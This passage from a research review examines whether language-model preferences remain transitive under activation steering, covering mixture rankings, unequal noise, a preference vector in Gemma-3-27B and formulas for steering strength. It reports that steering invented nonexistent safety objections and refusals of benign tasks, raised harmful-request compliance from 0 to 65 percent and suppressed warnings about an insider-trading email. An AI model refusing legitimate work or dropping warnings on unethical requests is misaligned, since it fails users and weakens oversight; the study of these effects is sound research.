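But conflicting values cannot explain why the model has several rankings for half-lives and city populations, where it is wrong about some items. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, forty-first in its dominant ranking but third in two others, which have a combined weight of 41 percent. Triples that include Denver violate strong transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple.

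The exact counts are uncertain because the fit allowed at most five rankings and, in the researchers' simulations, recovered up to four well but became less accurate at five. A value of 4.89 therefore shows little more than that there are many rankings. The mixture predicted held-out pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking mainly on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though OLMo 3 7B has an estimated 4.86 rankings of cities.

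Some violations also remain unexplained where the estimate is 1.00. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on the Moral Machine, but its deficit exceeds the simulated one by a median of 0.033. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess is 0.077. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores with occasional coin flips always satisfies strong transitivity. Either the fit missed some rankings in these cases, or something else causes the violations.

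### Unequal noise as an alternative

One candidate is that a model is less certain about some items than others. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues allows for this, and an extreme case shows how the test would respond to it. Suppose that x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula then gives

- x over y: Φ(1/√9.01) = 0.63
- y over z: Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00
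- x over z: Φ(2/√9.01) = 0.75

This triple has a shortfall of 0.25, although every majority agrees with the ranking x, y, z.

The null model of Chawla and colleagues cannot reproduce these rates. x and y have nearly equal average win rates (69 and 68 percent), so the null model gives them nearly the same chance of beating z. With enough comparisons, the test would reject a single ranking even though a single ranking produced the data. The test therefore rules out a single ranking with the same noise for every item, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues use.

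Denver shows how similar the two explanations can be. A mixture places the city high in some rankings and low in another, while a Thurstonian model would give it one middling utility with a large variance. The descriptions are not identical, because a bell curve has only one peak, but both would make Denver's comparisons less predictable than those of other cities. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

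However, unequal variances cannot produce a majority cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices on the Moral Machine. The model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This cycle is stronger evidence against a single ranking than the deficit is, but it is one triple out of 19,600. The deficit combines majority cycles with milder shortfalls, so it does not show how common the cycles are.

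A direct test would count the majority cycles and compare the total with what noise alone would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for choices between films. It compares the observed share of cyclic triples with the shares in two simulations that keep the same pairs and the same number of comparisons per pair. One simulation decides each comparison by a coin flip, and the other uses the model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores. The Bradley–Terry simulation is the stricter baseline, because almost any preference would produce fewer cycles than coin flips.

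*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has a ranking from how firmly it follows that ranking. Its weaker standard requires the model's choices on every pair to agree with a single ranking at least half the time, and its stricter standard requires at least 90 percent. These standards could help show whether steering makes a model follow a ranking less firmly or leaves it without one. If a model met both standards before steering but only the weaker one afterwards, some of its choices would have become less certain, but they would still fit a ranking.

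These violations are compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues report, because their figure of below 1 percent applies to the largest models, and none of the seven models here has more than 35 billion parameters. The smaller models may be the more relevant baseline for steering, which requires access to a model's internal state. Researchers outside the companies that build the largest models usually have that access only with open-weight models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one that Braun steered.

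### Improving an option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test whether a model chooses an option more often as the option gets better. They took statements from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each statement and its six new versions form a seven-step ladder along one property, such as the quality of a generator, from poor to excellent. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

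Each model then chose between each step and 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order, at temperature 0. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how the win rate against one statement changes over the seven steps. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

On average, 59.5 percent of curves met this condition across 16 model configurations. The share ranged from 10.1 percent for a version of GLM-4.5 with only its initial training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When two steps of the same ladder competed directly, the models chose the higher step, the better version, 97.3 percent of the time, but this ordering did not reliably carry over to comparisons with other statements.

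Larger models did not consistently score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 percent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 60.0. Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 versions to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7.

A falling win rate need not create a cycle, although Ajayi and colleagues describe a model that fails this test as having intransitive preferences. If the better version beats some statement 85 percent of the time and the original beats it 90 percent of the time, the curve fails the test, but both versions still beat the statement. A majority cycle would require the better version to lose to a statement that the original beats. The test is in effect another check of strong transitivity, which requires that if one option beats another at least half the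 time, it does at least as well against every third option. Unequal noise can therefore cause failures here too.

A model can also score high on strict monotonicity by not responding to the steps, because a completely flat curve never falls and therefore passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curves are nearly flat, and with reasoning only 58 percent of its individual curves show a statistically significant trend across the steps. The smallest GPT-5.4 without reasoning has the second-lowest score, yet 86 percent of its curves show such a trend. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50 percent at every step and would pass every time. If steering pushed a model towards a fixed answer, its strict monotonicity could rise to 100 percent, so the measure needs to be paired with a test for a trend.

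The GLM-4.5 base model's score, the lowest, may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They used its token probabilities, so even a tiny dip between steps counts as a failure. The other models gave 20 replies per comparison at temperature 0, where repeated replies tend to be identical, so neighbouring steps can tie exactly, and ties count as passes.

Steering an option more strongly and improving its wording should both make it win more often against every opponent. Without any steering, about 40 percent of the win-rate curves in this experiment dip at least once as the wording improves. An occasional dip as steering gets stronger is therefore weak evidence that the vector has damaged the model's preferences, unless the same model's curves rise steadily when only the wording improves.

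## Steering a preference vector in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues ran the closest published test of coherence under steering on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. They varied the strength of a vector derived from the model's utilities and recorded which tasks the model chose, but they did not refit the utilities with the vector switched on. Their results therefore show how far steering can change individual choices, but give only indirect evidence about whether one ranking still describes those choices.

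### From task choices to a vector

The options are tasks a user might give a chatbot. Gilg and colleagues took 6,000 of them from five public collections, which include real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project, gives the prompt. The prompt presents two tasks and instructs the model to begin with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete that task.

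The fitted utilities are fairly stable. In the earlier write-up, which used 10,000 tasks and about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Gilg and colleagues later refitted the utilities with each of the five collections removed in turn, and the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.99. These figures are a baseline for any refit under steering, because the utilities vary slightly between runs even without a vector.

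According to the earlier write-up, the utilities can predict at most about 87 percent of choices because the fit is imperfect. Ordinary noise in the model's choices could produce the same limit, since a decisiveness of 0.74 also caps accuracy on single replies at 87 percent.

To build the vector, Gilg and colleagues had the model read each task on its own and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 on held-out tasks, and at 0.83 when they held out a whole topic at a time.

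The probe predicts utilities best at layer 32 of the model's 62, but steering works best at earlier layers. At a strength of 0.05, the vector moved choices strongly only between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at layer 23.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the closing token from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer almost never flipped the choice up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and flipped almost none from layer 35 on. The model seems to store its choice at the closing token and read it from there before layer 35. Steering the task tokens at layer 23 would then act before the model has chosen. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

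### From 1 percent to 99 percent

For the main test, Gilg and colleagues used 150 pairs of tasks that were not used to train the probe, balanced between harmful and benign tasks. They showed the model each pair in both orders, adding the vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Among replies that chose a task, the model picked the one with the added vector about 1 percent of the time at a strength of −0.06 and about 99 percent at +0.06. Refusals stayed near their usual rate. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

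The two endpoints are the same finding. Adding the vector to the story and subtracting it from the equation can be described as steering the story at +0.06 or steering the equation at −0.06, so if the story wins 99 percent of the time, the equation wins 1 percent. For the same reason, the curve passes through 50 percent at zero strength, however strongly the model prefers one task in each pair.

Neither random answers nor a fixed answer can explain a rate of 99 percent, since either would give 50 percent. At 0.06, the model still responds to which task carries the vector, wherever that task appears in the prompt.

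The curve for the random vector stays flat at 50 percent, so a random vector does not systematically favour the task it is added to. It may still change individual choices, because the curve would also be flat if the vector made the model choose at random, or if it helped the steered task in half the pairs and hurt it in the other half. Checking this would require comparing the steered and unsteered choices pair by pair.

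The fixed-variance Thurstone model in the earlier write-up, which sets the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison to 1, converts these rates into utility gaps. A rate of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of 2.33 and a rate of 1 percent to a gap of −2.33, so moving the strength from −0.06 to +0.06 shifts the gap by about 4.65, or 0.39 for each 0.01 of strength. The estimated shift is sensitive to rounding because the rates are close to 0 and 100 percent. Rates of 98.5 and 1.5 percent would give a shift of 4.3, and rates of 99.4 and 0.6 percent would give 5.0.

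In a comparison with a second model, Gilg and colleagues report a swing of 0.94 for Gemma, apparently at a strength of 0.05. Because the design is symmetric, this implies rates of 3 and 97 percent and a shift of 3.76, close to the 3.88 expected if the shift were exactly proportional to strength. But both figures come from the flat ends of the curve, so they provide little evidence about small strengths.

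### What happens within a pair

The figure of 4.65 describes an average over pairs, and most pairs probably shift by more. Suppose that the vector adds the same amount b to the utility gap in every pair, and that the unsteered gaps follow a bell curve across pairs with standard deviation s. Counting each task of a pair as the steered one equally often centres those gaps on zero. The pooled rate is then

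Φ(b / √(1 + s²)).

If s is 2, a pooled rate of 99 percent requires b to be 5.2, so the shift from one end of the curve to the other would be 10.4. The true shift would be 4.65 only if every pair started out as a tie.

Pairs of one harmful and one benign task support the same conclusion. Gilg and colleagues report that steering controls these choices about as strongly as the others. If the unsteered model picks the benign task 99 percent of the time, a strength of +0.06 has to move the gap by 4.65 on its own to make the harmful task win 99 percent of the time. That is twice the shift estimated from the pooled curve.

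A constant shift could produce the 99 percent rate, but the vector could also fully determine the choice in 147 of the 150 pairs and have no effect on the other three, which would each contribute a rate of 50 percent. Such uneven effects might leave a task with no single utility that fits all its comparisons, and the pooled curve cannot distinguish them from a constant shift.

### Raising a task and lowering a task

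Gilg and colleagues also steered one task at a time, which partly tests whether the vector adds a fixed amount of utility. If it does, steering a task up should help it as much as steering it down hurts it, and steering one task should have half the effect of steering both. Half of 2.33 is about 1.16, so on the pooled curve the steered task should win 88 percent of the time at +0.06 and 12 percent at −0.06.

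When both tasks were benign, however, steering one down controlled the choice perfectly at high strengths, while steering one up gave it only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the upward effect saturates because the model may already value most ordinary tasks highly. If so, when they steer two benign tasks in opposite directions, the task steered up wins mainly because the other has become unattractive.

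A ceiling is inconsistent with the vector adding a constant to utility, but it is compatible with a single ranking. Each task, with its dose of the vector, can still have one utility that explains its results against every alternative. The same dose just raises utility less near the top. However, a ceiling would affect the measures of coherence. If an experimenter raised all the benign tasks together, their utilities would bunch up and choices between them would move towards 50 percent. Decisiveness would fall and cycle probability would rise, as they would with added noise, even though the order of the tasks had not changed.

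If saturation is the right explanation, steering should be able to raise the model's preference for tasks it dislikes. One result supports this, though it concerns compliance rather than choice. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector at every token in layer 25 with a strength of 0.05, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 percent.

They also steered the model while it played six personas, each described in a paragraph at the start of the prompt. One is an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty and dislikes constructive work. The shift in the last column below is calculated from the reported rates.

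| Persona and tokens steered | Steered task chosen, most negative strength | Steered task chosen, most positive strength | Shift in utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, both tasks | 1% | 99% | 4.65 |
| Average of six personas, both tasks | 5% | 95% | 3.29 |
| Evil, both tasks | 5.9% | 94.1% | 3.13 |
| Evil, one task | 25.7% | 71.9% | 1.23 |

For the evil persona, a constant addition to utility predicts rates of 22 and 78 percent when the vector is applied to only one task. The observed rates are 26 and 72 percent, so the effects are somewhat smaller than predicted, but raising and lowering now have similar effects. This fits the saturation account, because the evil persona dislikes benign tasks, so those tasks have room to rise. However, the rates pool harmful and benign tasks, so a ceiling effect on the harmful tasks and a floor effect on the benign ones could cancel out in the average.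 That would also explain why the effects are smaller than predicted.

### Value or prominence

The vector might control choices without changing how much the model values a task. A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* objected that the probe could be detecting which content the reply is likely to focus on. Adding the vector would then mark a task as the next thing to write about. The author replied that the probe is trained on one task at a time, with no choice to make. That addresses the concern about training, but adding the vector to a prompt with two tasks could still make one of them more prominent.

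Better evidence comes from a test that involves no choice between tasks. Gilg and colleagues gave the model long business requests with an ethical problem buried in them, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to the problematic passage suppressed the warning the model would otherwise give. In harmless versions of the same requests, subtracting the vector from the matching passage made the model object to nonexistent problems in 49 percent of replies, compared with 2 percent when they steered a neutral passage of similar length. These results make more sense if the vector makes content seem better or worse than if it only makes text more prominent. If it only made text more prominent, adding it to the problematic passage should have produced more warnings.

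The evil persona picks the benign task when the vector is added to that task. This is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vector makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because steering should then push the persona towards the harmful task every time. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how prominent a task is.

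When the experimenter steers every token of an open-ended request, very strong steering in either direction makes the model less compliant. At a strength of −0.05, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. At +0.05, it refused tasks as beneath it. Its rating of its own willingness, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 at the negative extreme to 12 at the positive extreme. The vector therefore seems to change the model's attitude in a consistent direction, even though compliance does not follow. If an experimenter steered a whole prompt of options, the model could choose some tasks more often at first and then less often as steering got stronger.

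### How the strength range was set

Gilg and colleagues first chose layer 23 using 50 pairs and strengths up to 0.05. They then sampled the 150 pairs separately from the same pool, but two of them were also in the first set and 38 contained at least one task from it. They extended the range of strengths to 0.06 after looking at the results on the 150 pairs, so they describe the range as exploratory.

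The late extension casts little doubt on the main effect, which was already nearly complete at 0.05. It matters more for where steering starts to do damage. In a later sweep up to 0.10, Gilg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each output was coherent. Coherence declined beyond 0.06, and about 90 percent of outputs were judged coherent at 0.10. They therefore show the curve only up to 0.06.

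Their check measures output validity, or whether the text still makes sense as an answer. A model could pass it at every steering strength and still choose in cycles, preferring task A to B, B to C, and C to A, because an answer's validity doesn't depend on which task the model rejected. Nine in ten outputs are still valid at a strength of 0.10, so the range from 0.06 to 0.10 would be a good place to look for a breakdown in preferences before invalid replies dominate the data.

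The limit also depends heavily on where the vector is added. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token at layer 25, the judge rejected at most 4 percent of outputs up to a strength of 0.05, then 11 percent at 0.07 and 97 percent at 0.10. At the same nominal strength, steering only the task tokens at layer 23 spoiled about 10 percent of outputs. The two setups also used different layers and prompts, but most of the gap plausibly comes from leaving the instructions and the model's reply unsteered.

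### Other layers and a larger model

The strong result on Gemma depends on the layer. In the earlier write-up, steering with a probe direction from around the middle of the network shifted the choice rate by only about 17 percentage points on 300 pairs where the model's unsteered choice was uncertain. The effect peaked at a strength of 0.03, and outputs lost coherence beyond 0.05. The probe had performed best at layer 31. If the vector was also added at that layer, it missed layers 17 to 26, where Gilg and colleagues later found strong effects. That would explain most of the difference between the two results.

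Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, likewise found no robust effect from steering Gemma-3-27B at layer 31. The models read passages about two meaningless "zones" while a vector for positive or negative feeling was active for one of them. Berg and Kaiser then switched the vector off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The passages were worded the same at every strength, so only the stored activations could carry the effect. Five of the seven models tested leaned towards the zone with the more positive steering, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B did not do so reliably. Every model was steered at its middle layer, so the null result for Gemma may be due to the choice of layer. The vector also came from emotional passages, not from choices.

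For Qwen-3.5-122B, trying other layers did not help. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe predicts this model's utilities even better than Gemma's, with a held-out correlation of about 0.95 at layer 38. But steering along the probe's direction at a strength of 0.05 changed the choice rate by only −5 to +6 percentage points across six layers. They then raised the strength at layer 38 in steps from 0.1 to 2.0. At 2.0, the added vector is twice as long as the average residual-stream vector. The swing in the choice rate stayed between 5 and 17 points and did not grow steadily with strength.

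This pilot used only ten pairs, which is too few to measure a small effect but enough to rule out one as large as Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and that steering a single direction is known to work less well in such models. Whatever the cause, the Qwen result shows that a direction can predict utilities very accurately without letting an experimenter control them. It also means that the strength curve comes from Gemma alone.

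### Removing the direction

Even in Gemma, where steering with the preference vector works well, the model can choose without that direction. Gilg and colleagues deleted the component of the residual stream along the preference vector at every token and had the model choose again. Its most common choice stayed the same in 98 to 99 percent of pairs, including when they deleted the component at layer 23. Deleting a random direction instead left 75 to 96 percent of choices the same.

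They suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over enough other directions to survive the loss of this one. They add that removing any single direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the random deletions, which changed up to a quarter of the choices. It is surprising that those deletions had any visible effect, because on average only about 1.4 percent of a vector's length lies along a random direction in a space of that size. Until someone explains that effect, the comparison is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses.

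Steering with a vector can work even when removing that vector has little effect, because the added vector may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports such a mismatch in two other models, and cautions that a selective effect does not show that steering has recreated a natural state. In Gemma, the vector may override the model's usual basis for choosing instead of adjusting it. If so, the steered choices could still be coherent, but the coherence of the unsteered choices would not guarantee that.

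### Persona prompts, where the utilities were refitted

Gilg and colleagues measured choices over the 6,000 tasks again under each of the six persona prompts and fitted a separate set of utilities to each, which they did not do for steering. These utilities correlated with the Assistant's at between −0.15 and 0.45, with the evil persona lowest. As a check, they added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" to the default model. The correlation was 0.975, so adding a prompt does not by itself explain the changes.

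The new utilities are orderly. The mathematician's favourites include a problem about colliding steel balls, and the slacker's include a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. The earlier write-up reports a firmer test, using prompts that gave the model a passion or distaste for a topic such as cheese. The refitted utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the default ones, but the original probe predicted them from activations recorded under the new prompts, with a correlation of 0.63. It could not have done so if the utilities had been fitted to pure noise. A prompt can therefore rearrange Gemma's preferences almost completely while leaving much of their structure in place, although a correlation of 0.63 does not rule out cycles among closely ranked tasks.

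The same may not hold for the vector, even though it controls the same choices. A persona prompt is ordinary text like the model's training data, and it applies to every task in every comparison. In the main steering runs, the task that gains the vector changes from pair to pair, so the results cannot test transitivity. Steering one task at a time would avoid that problem if the experimenter always steered the same tasks, but 150 pairs would still not be enough. A random draw of 150 pairs from 1,000 tasks is very unlikely to include three tasks that are all compared with each other, and without such a triple there is no cycle to find.

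The missing experiment could reuse the method Gilg and colleagues used while selecting their personas. They fitted utilities to Gemma's choices among 500 tasks, once under each of 15 prompts and once with no prompt. Sixteen such fits would cover 16 steering strengths if the vector were always applied to the same half of the tasks.

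## How the odds of a choice change as steering gets stronger

Gilg and colleagues measured a curve that runs from 1 to 99 percent, but it pools many pairs of tasks, so it does not show how the vector affects any single comparison. Two papers give formulas for this. In the first formula, each unit of steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds of an answer. The second multiplies the log-odds by a factor that shrinks at high strengths. Neither paper covers rankings of options, so applying the formulas to preferences requires some inference.

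### A constant added to the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume that a model represents a concept, such as a psychopathic personality, as a direction in its residual stream. They also assume that the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept are a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, plus a constant. Write this as w·h + b, where h is the residual stream and w holds the weights. Adding m·v to h gives

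w·(h + m·v) + b = (w·h + b) + m(w·v).

The first bracket is the log-odds without steering. The last term does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. With a = w·v, steering at strength m adds a·m to the log-odds.

If the log-odds of a choice rise in a straight line with steering strength, its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of 2 percent, and each unit of strength adds 2. Four units then raise the probability from 2 percent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The two middle steps add 38 percentage points each and the two outer steps only 10, although every step adds the same amount to the log-odds. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a similar rule for individual tokens in a simplified model.

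Bigelow and colleagues interpret the constant in Bayesian terms. The log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. In their account, steering changes the starting odds of the concept, while examples in the prompt supply evidence for it. With N examples, the log-odds are

a·m + b + γN^k,

where k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

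### The persona experiments

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say various statements. The statements came from five sets, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "Yes" is the answer that fits the persona for half of the statements. The researchers put between 0 and 128 examples of persona-consistent answers in the prompt and added a difference-of-means vector at layer 12, where a first test had shown the largest effect.

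They then fitted a, b, γ and k separately for each set, using probabilities at 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples, each averaged over 100 prompts. To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths and fitted the formula to the rest. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The correlations were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that the model already tends to show. Steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini.

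These correlations are a fairly weak test of the formula's exact shape. Adding examples moves the model from rarely matching the persona to almost always matching it, so any smooth curve with roughly the right threshold would correlate highly with the data. A more specific test is whether the formula predicts how steering strength changes the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely answer. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the observed values.

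The formula also holds only within a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues tested strengths up to 10 in either direction, but their main results cover −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Well beyond these ranges, the probability of a persona-consistent answer returned to 50 percent, even with many examples in the prompt. They describe this as chance, but it could also come from a model that answered "Yes" to everything, because "Yes" is the matching answer for half of the statements.

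### When a constant changes a ranking

Now take a choice between two options, x and y, whose log-odds equal the difference between their utilities, ux − uy, as in the Bradley–Terry model. An equal push on both utilities cancels out, so the vector can change the ranking only if some options carry the concept more strongly than others. Let c be the amount that one unit of strength adds to an option's utility. The log-odds of choosing x over y become

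(ux − uy) + m(cx − cy).

Suppose that the story, the equation and the table have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and that the vector changes only the table's utility, with c = 1. The table's utility equals the equation's at a strength of 1 and the story's at a strength of 2. At a strength of 3, the model chooses the table over the story 73 percent of the time. Each option still has a single utility at any given strength, so no strength can produce a majority cycle.

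Under the additive account, each option's utility is a straight line in m. Two straight lines cross at most once, so steering can reverse the preference between two options at most once as it gets stronger. If the table overtook the story and later fell behind again, with enough replies to rule out sampling noise, a constant push on each option could not explain it.

### Does every prompt get the same constant?

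The additive account implies that changing the prompt shifts the S-curve sideways without changing its shape. A prompt that makes the answer less likely before steering therefore needs more steering to reach 50 percent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared ordinary chat prompts with prompts that made the model an agent with tools. In all five cases included in the main comparison, a sideways shift explained the difference better than a vertical rescaling did. With agent prompts, Gemma-3-12B reached half of the full effect at 62 percent of the steering strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21 percent more strength than in chat.

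But in three of the five cases, the size of the shift depended on whether Pinto measured it low or high on the curve, so the curves were not exact copies of each other. The additive account is therefore a reasonable first approximation for average behaviour in a given setting.

The additive account does much worse on single questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its behaviour and opinions. For each question, they measured how much the vector changed the log-odds, which is the difference between the two answers' scores. The additive account predicts the same change for every question in a set, but the log-odds moved the wrong way for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 percent in the most reliable set to 50 percent in the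 least reliable, so the account nearly holds for some vectors and fails for others.

Bigelow and colleagues would not have seen such variation, because they fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts. They acknowledge that the formula describes averages better than it describes the raw data. An average can follow a smooth S-curve even when many of the individual questions respond more strongly, more weakly or in the opposite direction.

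One explanation is that concepts overlap. The derivation assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, so that pushing along one doesn't affect the others. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent more concepts than that, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026). In their account, a steering vector averaged over many examples deviates from the ideal direction for any particular input. The deviation may help or hinder the intended change, depending on which other concepts are involved, and the difference between two activations isn't enough to determine which. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering for sadness also affected a model's measured belief in anger.

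This kind of overlap doesn't necessarily make preferences incoherent. If a sadness vector also changes the utility of options that involve anger, the ranking will change in ways the experimenter did not intend, but each option can still have a single utility that explains all of its comparisons.

Steering can create a cycle of preferences when its push on an option depends on the opponent. Start again with utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and suppose that the vector adds 3 to the table's log-odds against the story but only 0.5 against the equation. The table now beats the story 73 percent of the time, the story beats the equation 73 percent of the time, and the equation still beats the table 62 percent of the time. The vector has produced a majority cycle, with a cycle probability of 0.36, without making the model any noisier. Braun and colleagues found that the push can vary widely between questions,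 but they did not compare options in this way, so their results do not show that such cycles occur.

### Linear, transitional and flat regions

The second account, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers what happens at higher strengths. It studies Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct steered at layer 14 and Gemma-2-9B-IT steered at layer 20, the same layers Bigelow and colleagues used in these models. Its data consist of psychopathy questions, open-ended questions about seeking power, and prompts for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

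Each prompt has two prepared completions, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. For a restaurant review, these might be a sentence praising the food and a sentence complaining about it. Xu and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each completion, without having it write anything, and took the logarithm of the ratio, which they call the preference log-odds.

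As steering gets stronger, the preference log-odds typically pass through three regions. Near zero steering strength, they change in a roughly straight line, as in the additive account. The trend then changes in a transitional region, and the curve flattens in the third. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

They also measured output validity, which they call "utility", as the combined probability of the two completions. It is highest near zero steering strength, then declines and levels off. This measure suits psychopathy questions, where a valid reply has to be one of two answers, but works less well for restaurant reviews, because a good review that differs from both completions would be scored as a failure.

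### The decay formula

Xu and colleagues explain the flattening with a geometric version of Braun's hypothesis that large shifts take activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. They assume that the activations for inputs the model handles well lie in a limited region, often called a manifold. The further a vector pushes an activation from this region, the less reliably the later layers can process it.

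They represent this loss of reliability with a factor D(m) between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the later layers still process the activation normally:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the learned region, L sets how far the activation can move before D drops much, and p controls how quickly D falls after that. All three take separate values for positive and negative steering. D peaks at m₀ and falls as the strength grows beyond it. The peak need not be at zero, and in some experiments a little steering slightly raised output validity.

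The preference log-odds are then

(ω·h + αm)·D(m) + b.

The term ω·h depends on the prompt, αm is the push from steering, and b is a constant that does not decay. When D is close to 1, the formula is approximately the additive one.

A positive value of αm makes the concept more likely, even though Xu and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the whole expression when they write the probability. They define the logistic function as 1/(1 + e^η) instead of the usual 1/(1 + e^−η), so it falls as η rises, which cancels the minus sign. Bigelow and colleagues use the same convention.

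As m grows without limit, the prompt's contribution, ω·h·D, always goes to zero. The behavior of the steering term, αm·D, depends on p, because αm grows while D shrinks. If p is greater than ½, D shrinks faster than αm grows, and the log-odds approach b. If p is exactly ½, the two balance, and the curve flattens at b + α√L for positive steering. If p is less than ½, the steering term keeps growing. A flat curve at a high level therefore does not prove that the prompt still affects the model's choice.

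### How well the formula fits

Xu and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in a curve that the formula explains. It exceeds 0.95 in most settings for preference log-odds and typically exceeds 0.97 for output validity. The table gives the preference results for difference-of-means vectors. The last column shows how well the curve fitted to the training questions matches the test questions without refitting.

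| Model and data | Fit to training questions | New fit to test questions | Training curve on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The close fits in the first two columns are weak evidence for the explanation. The formula has nine adjustable numbers (α, ω·h, b, and two values each for m₀, L and p) and the curves are smooth, so we would expect a close fit even if the explanation were wrong. The last column is a harder test. A negative R² means that the curve predicts worse than a flat line at the average. The formula can fit a new set of questions if its numbers are readjusted, but the numbers that fit one set do not always work for another.

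The formula also allows preference and output validity to decay at different rates. If both decline because activations have left the region the model learned to handle, their decay curves should be similar. Fitting each curve separately does not test whether they are, even if both fits are good.

Some kind of decay term is still necessary, because a plain S-curve fitted across a breakdown can be badly wrong. In one of Pinto's agent experiments, with OLMo-2-7B, the measured effect was 0.995 at a strength of 30 and about zero at 43. The fitted curve sloped downward and put its midpoint at 37, after the collapse. It implied that the model needed about 20 units more strength as an agent than in chat, whereas the points where the data cross 50 percent implied that it needed about 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

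### What decay would do to preferences

Xu and colleagues do not apply their formula to rankings, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from it. D multiplies the part of the log-odds that depends on the prompt, so differences in log-odds between prompts shrink in proportion to D. If ω·h is +2 for one prompt and −2 for another, their log-odds are 4 apart when D is 1, 1 apart when D is 0.25, and equal when D is 0.

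The table shows results for these two prompts with α = 1, b = 0, m₀ = 0, L = 12 and p = 1. These values are invented for illustration.

| Strength m | D | Log-odds, first prompt | Log-odds, second prompt | Gap | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 88% and 12% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 95% and 50% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 88% and 73% |
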